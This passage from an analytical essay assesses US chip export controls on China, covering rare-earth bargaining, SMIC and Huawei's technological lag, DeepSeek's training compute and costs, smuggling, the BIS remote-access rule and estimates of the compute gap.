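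Capri told the US-ASEAN Business Council in February 2025 that replacing Chinese supply by rebuilding most rare earth mining and processing in North America was "a decades-long process" that would be unprofitable without government money. He added that the Australian producer Lynas still depended heavily on China for processing.

Beijing has put pressure on the allies too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and the shortage shut down Honda factories in Mexico, according to CSIS. The Dutch suspended the takeover order in November. That was a real concession, but it concerned ownership of an ordinary chip company, and the Dutch kept their export controls on ASML.

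In April 2026 China also issued regulations allowing countermeasures against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. If China applied them to the MATCH Act, ASML might face Chinese penalties for obeying American law.

### Did rare earths win back the H20?

Capri thought that China's mineral controls had probably helped Huang regain permission to sell the H20, and there is good evidence that minerals mattered. American and Chinese negotiators reached a framework in London on 9 and 10 June 2025. On 27 June China's commerce ministry confirmed that it would approve eligible rare earth exports and that Washington would lift some restrictions. Soon afterwards, according to Caixin Global (2025), American suppliers of chip design software regained their Chinese customers. In mid-July Nvidia announced that it expected to resume H20 sales.

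Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," as PC Gamer reported, an unusually direct admission from the official whose department issues the licences. He may have had a reason to present the reversal as part of a bargain, since his reliance argument had convinced few critics. Still, his account fits the order of events, which alone wouldn't prove a trade.

The evidence doesn't show how much Huang's lobbying added. Rhodium Group, a research firm, sees the reversal as both an implicit admission that Chinese coercion works and a sign that the administration was open to Nvidia's persuasion. Capri's suggestion that the coercion and the lobbying helped each other is plausible, though the officials' statements support only the part about minerals. If the officials are right, China could win a concession on chips by bargaining directly with Washington, without breaking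 the coalition.

### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-sufficiency?

Capri told ITIF that Xi Jinping had said "time and time again" that self-sufficiency in strategic technology was critical to China's success. Capri said the chip wars and repeated American controls had only strengthened this view. The usual reply is that Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency well before the AI chip rules. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year.

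Capri doesn't really disagree, since he traces China's own decoupling back decades. The controls didn't create that policy, but they did change the incentives of Chinese companies, which had often preferred foreign suppliers whatever the government wanted. A company that could suddenly lose its foreign supplier has a reason to try a Chinese one. According to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), SMIC earned 90.8 percent of its revenue in China in the third quarter of 2026. The share was about three-quarters in 2022. The AI boom and state support also contributed to the rise.

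ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Dassen has sales to protect, but the controls do give Chinese companies a reason to build their own tools. They also deprive those companies of machines, parts and engineers they need to catch up. Industry observers quoted by Ma in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times say that domestic substitution is now irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If that's true, relaxing the rules would do little to slow China's efforts and would let Chinese companies buy better equipment in the meantime.

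### How far behind are SMIC and Huawei?

In his February 2025 interview, Capri said that the United States and a handful of friendly countries, such as the Netherlands and Japan, "probably have a 10-to-15-year lead" in the supply chains for the most advanced chips. He said the lead would hold until somebody else worked out how to build the critical machinery, tooling and chemicals, or found another way to make advanced chips on a large scale. That condition makes the estimate hard to refute, because a Chinese breakthrough after five years wouldn't strictly contradict it. The estimate is more useful as a rough guess at how long the machinery would take to copy.

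Chinese chip output is growing. SMIC's revenue was a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier. These figures are weak evidence about advanced processors, because SMIC makes many older kinds of chip and attributed the better-than-expected quarter partly to controllers and other supporting chips for AI systems. Estimates of AI chip output are less certain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, far fewer than SMIC's planned factory capacity would suggest.

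*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei now expects its Ascend 960DT processor to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and promises new chips every year through 2029. These launch dates don't show how many working chips SMIC can supply. Huawei is also improving the connections between processors so that customers can link more of them to make up for weaker individual chips. This is a partial version of Capri's "alternative method", and it uses more silicon and electricity.

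In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reported that a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor found that SMIC had packed its circuits more densely but still trailed global competitors significantly in efficiency. Lee classes the process as 7-nanometre. TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018 and at 5 nanometres in 2020, which puts SMIC roughly six to eight years behind, less than Capri's range. But SMIC was only about five years behind when its 7-nanometre chips appeared in Huawei's phones in 2023, so the gap seems to have widened since the allies' controls took effect.

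For lithography machines, 10 to 15 years is more realistic. Chipmakers began mass production with EUV around 2019, about 13 years after ASML shipped its first prototypes. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government aimed to make them by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. If China met the later date, its first working chips would still come about 11 years after mass production with EUV began elsewhere, and ASML needed years more to make its own machines reliable enough for mass production.

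## DeepSeek and whether the controls slow Chinese AI

China may be years away from having its own EUV machines, but its AI companies can get compute in other ways or reduce how much they need. According to the Hinrich Foundation's summary of Capri's August 2023 paper, China could close the gap with the United States in four ways: using slightly older AI chips, buying on a growing black market, developing home-grown talent, and breaking the coalition behind the controls.

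How good a model a company can train depends roughly on how many chips it has, how fast they are, how long it runs them and how well its engineers use each calculation. A company can make up for slower chips by using more of them. An H100 does about three times as many 16-bit operations per second as an A100, so three A100s can replace it, though they use more electricity and need more connections. Smuggling gives companies more chips. Good engineers get more out of each chip, and export rules can do little to prevent that. Splitting the coalition would take longest to help China, which would have to buy Dutch and Japanese machines, install them and then make the chips.

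The summary does not mention that a Chinese company can rent chips in another country or train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Both workarounds have since become central.

### Capri's reading of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a version trained to reason through problems step by step. Investors had assumed that leading models needed Nvidia's best chips, and soon after R1's release Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value.

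Capri responded with a commentary for the Singapore broadcaster CNA, which the university's *Thought Leadership* page lists under 31 January. Capri argued that whoever had the most advanced chips had been expected to control the AI race. If developers could do without those chips by building on open-source AI, export controls would be less effective, at least for generative AI. Countries with second-tier chip industries could then reach the first tier in AI, and countries such as Malaysia might avoid having to choose between Washington and Beijing.

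Capri also gave reasons for doubt. DeepSeek had started with about 10,000 A100s stockpiled before the controls, and those chips might have mattered more than the company let on. He recalled that SMIC had used stockpiled Dutch machines to make the supposedly home-grown processor in Huawei's 2023 phone. Yet he concluded that DeepSeek had clearly "changed the rules of the AI game", a stronger claim than such a conditional argument can support.

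Four weeks later, Capri gave the US-ASEAN Business Council a more cautious view. He said DeepSeek would be a "game changer" if other countries could conclude from it that they no longer needed advanced chips. He expected the United States and its partners to keep their long lead in chipmaking "absent a genuine DeepSeek AI breakthrough".

This argument is conditional. American leverage shrinks if good models no longer need advanced chips, but most of it remains if DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's chips and on distillation from American models. The evidence since then mostly supports the second possibility, but DeepSeek did train a strong model with far fewer chips than its rivals were using.

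### The chips and the $6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour), or about eight weeks on that cluster. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

That sum covers only the official training run. The report says the figure excludes earlier research and the test runs DeepSeek used to choose its architecture, algorithms and data. The report also treats the chips as rented, so the figure leaves out the cost of buying them. Capri therefore confuses the cost of one run with the cost of developing the model when he writes of a "mere US$6 million investment". The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that estimates for the whole V3 project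 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the $294,000 for R1 came on top of the cost of V3.

V3's training run still used little compute for a model of its ability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better even though its training took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3's.

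Most of the difference comes from the design of the model. Training takes roughly six calculations per token (a short piece of text) for each parameter (a model weight) in use. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token. V3 has 671 billion, but its "mixture of experts" design divides the model into many parts and uses only a few at a time, so it uses about 37 billion parameters on each token. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, while training Llama on 15.6 trillion took about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

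*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own general formulas to check DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million GPU hours. The formulas predicted about 2.5 million, and the paper concluded that DeepSeek's training fit the known relationship between a model's size, data and compute. The reported run is therefore believable, but the check can't show how many other runs came before it.

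The number of chips DeepSeek owned is less certain. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* says DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and a cluster of 50,000 H800s. If that's right, V3's cluster was about 4 percent of DeepSeek's H800s.

In September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. DeepSeek said it had used the A100s for preparatory experiments and trained R1 itself on 512 H800s. American officials had alleged in June that DeepSeek also had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

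Even without the disputed H100s, then, DeepSeek relied on Nvidia. The House Select Committee on China also found that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The Logic of US China AI Competition* (2026).

Allen told Congress that there was "some merit" to parts of the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls had failed, but he rejected the further claim that developing and serving strong models no longer takes huge numbers of advanced American chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but he would have had little reason to complain about them if DeepSeek could do without advanced chips.

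### Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT?

Capri told the Council that DeepSeek "took ChatGPT data that was open source" and distilled it. His commentary had referred to "ChatGPT's existing open-source model". ChatGPT was not open source. Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI didn't publish the weights of the models behind its chatbot, and its terms forbade using ChatGPT's answers to build competing models. Some users had posted their conversations online, where anyone could collect them, but that did not make the model open.

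The commentary also said that DeepSeek had adapted a pre-trained model by "fine-tuning", or training it further. DeepSeek couldn't have fine-tuned ChatGPT into V3 without ChatGPT's weights, and the technical report describes training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Distillation is more plausible because it needs only the stronger model's answers.

GMT8 Press (2025) reports that OpenAI researchers suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had used their models' outputs to train R1. In the *Nature* material, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some AI-generated text. No public evidence establishes how much R1 drew on OpenAI's models.

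Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a more specific accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but it attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. That is a tiny amount of text compared with V3's training data, though a small set of good examples can be valuable late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools.

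Distillation weakens chip controls because the company that trained the stronger model has already paid for much of the compute. But it works best for catching up, because someone has to build the stronger model first. It also leaves Chinese developers partly dependent on American ones, who can close suspicious accounts but can't easily spot them all.

### Smuggled chips

In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that tracks illicit networks, published evidence that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China. Chinese government records showed that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of the chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Trade records also showed 50 shipments, totalling about $13.4 million,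 going to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

These quantities are small. The universities paid about $30,000 a chip, and at that price the 50 shipments would amount to some 440 chips. Adding the universities' purchases brings the total to only a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek used for V3. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it could count only chips named in the records it had, and smugglers presumably try to keep those names out.

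The third finding involves far more money. Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the congressional inquiries, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but this doesn't establish that the hardware went there. BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

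### Chinese companies' data centres abroad

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can buy or rent them outside China. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

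Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that American officials feared Chinese companies had used the confusion to buy servers with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through foreign subsidiaries. BIS said in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had remained in force, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* Data centres that had already received chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice, Hogan Lovells notes.

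The guidance also did not cover renting, so a Chinese developer could still use chips owned by, for example, a Malaysian data centre company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Because this is an interim final rule, it has been in force since 19 November 2026, even though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

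It contains two licence requirements. One applies worldwide to data-centre chips that provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The other covers advanced chips going to any final user in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

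Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. An H100 has a total processing performance of 15,824, so about 758 of them reach the limit. The cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 would have had a total of 32 million, but 758 H100s could in principle complete the same run in about five months. The rule makes it much harder to rent enough compute for the largest models of 2026, but still allows enough to train something like the model that caused the alarm in January 2025.

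Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule could be close to a ban or quite permissive depending on who reviews them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. Inspectors may struggle to confirm that a customer is using rented chips only for recommendations.

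In February 2025 Capri predicted that the Trump administration would scrutinise "countries like Malaysia, Vietnam, Singapore, and Mexico". Malaysia and Singapore are on the November list. Mexico and Vietnam are not, although the October 2023 rules had already required licences for Vietnam. The forecast was right about the direction of policy, but it wasn't daring, because the Biden administration had capped chip sales to all four countries in January 2025.

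Capri also asked in that interview how far a country like Malaysia could keep building data centres without leading American chips. DeepSeek's published weights help because a Malaysian company can run the model without training its own, but it still needs chips to do so. The exemption for American companies may also push Malaysia towards American cloud providers, which can bring in chips more easily than local providers can. That would work against Capri's hope that DeepSeek might widen the choice available.

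### How large is the compute gap?

Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 how American policy could change the ratio between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies. In one scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, Washington strictly enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027 from 6 times China's compute to 12. The ratios for 2030 depend heavily on how many AI chips China can make for itself:

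| American policy | 2030 ratio if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030 ratio if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals and supervised renting | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in both columns. But opponents of the controls, including Huang, argue that tighter rules would make Chinese production grow faster. If they are completely right, the fair comparison is between slow growth under deals and fast growth under strict enforcement, and both give a ratio of 5 to 1. Strict enforcement would then give the United States a larger lead for a few years, but no extra lead by 2030. This assumes the controls account for the whole difference between slow and fast growth, which is unlikely given how much Beijing was already spending on chips.

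### Why Chinese models can be close behind

The best Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones than readers might expect from these ratios. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

A country can have much less compute than the leader and still trail by only a short time, because the field moves so fast. Epoch has also estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows at least fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these trends multiply what developers can achieve by about 12 each year. A country with 1/k of the leader's compute would then trail by roughly log k ÷ log 12 years, which is about nine months for a ratio of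 7 to 1 and a year for 12 to 1. Doubling the leader's advantage would add only a little over three months.

This rough calculation assumes that both countries share the same improvements in method and put similar proportions of their chips into their best models. It still gives a sense of what successful controls would look like, and a Chinese model arriving several months after its American equivalent is well within what they would allow.

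There are other reasons a small gap doesn't show that the controls failed. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. Chips also last for years, so DeepSeek could train V3 on H800s more than a year after BIS had banned further sales. And followers can learn from published research and distil the leader's models, which makes catching up cheaper than leading. Chinese models being behind doesn't prove that the controls work either, because American companies were already ahead before October 2022.

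Comparing only the best models also overlooks the compute needed to run experiments and to serve a model to everyone who wants it. In February 2025 DeepSeek had to stop selling new credit to business customers because it was short of server capacity.

Critics of a policy centred on hardware have a good point about efficiency, though. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that better algorithms would keep improving models even if compute stopped growing, and that export controls can't completely prevent a country from building models near the frontier. Washington can't use export licences to restrict ideas that DeepSeek has already published. But American companies can use the same ideas on more chips and run more experiments to find the next ones. Efficiency gains therefore undermine the controls most where the aim is to keep China from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as a model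 that can help with cyberattacks, but do much less to help China take the lead.

The value of a lead of a few months depends on what AI can do in that time. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls believe that the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in compute before AI can build its successors without human help. They also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if the controls slow China's as well. Huang and others expect self-improvement to be one more step in a gradual process. They think a few months' delay matters little and that keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips matters more.
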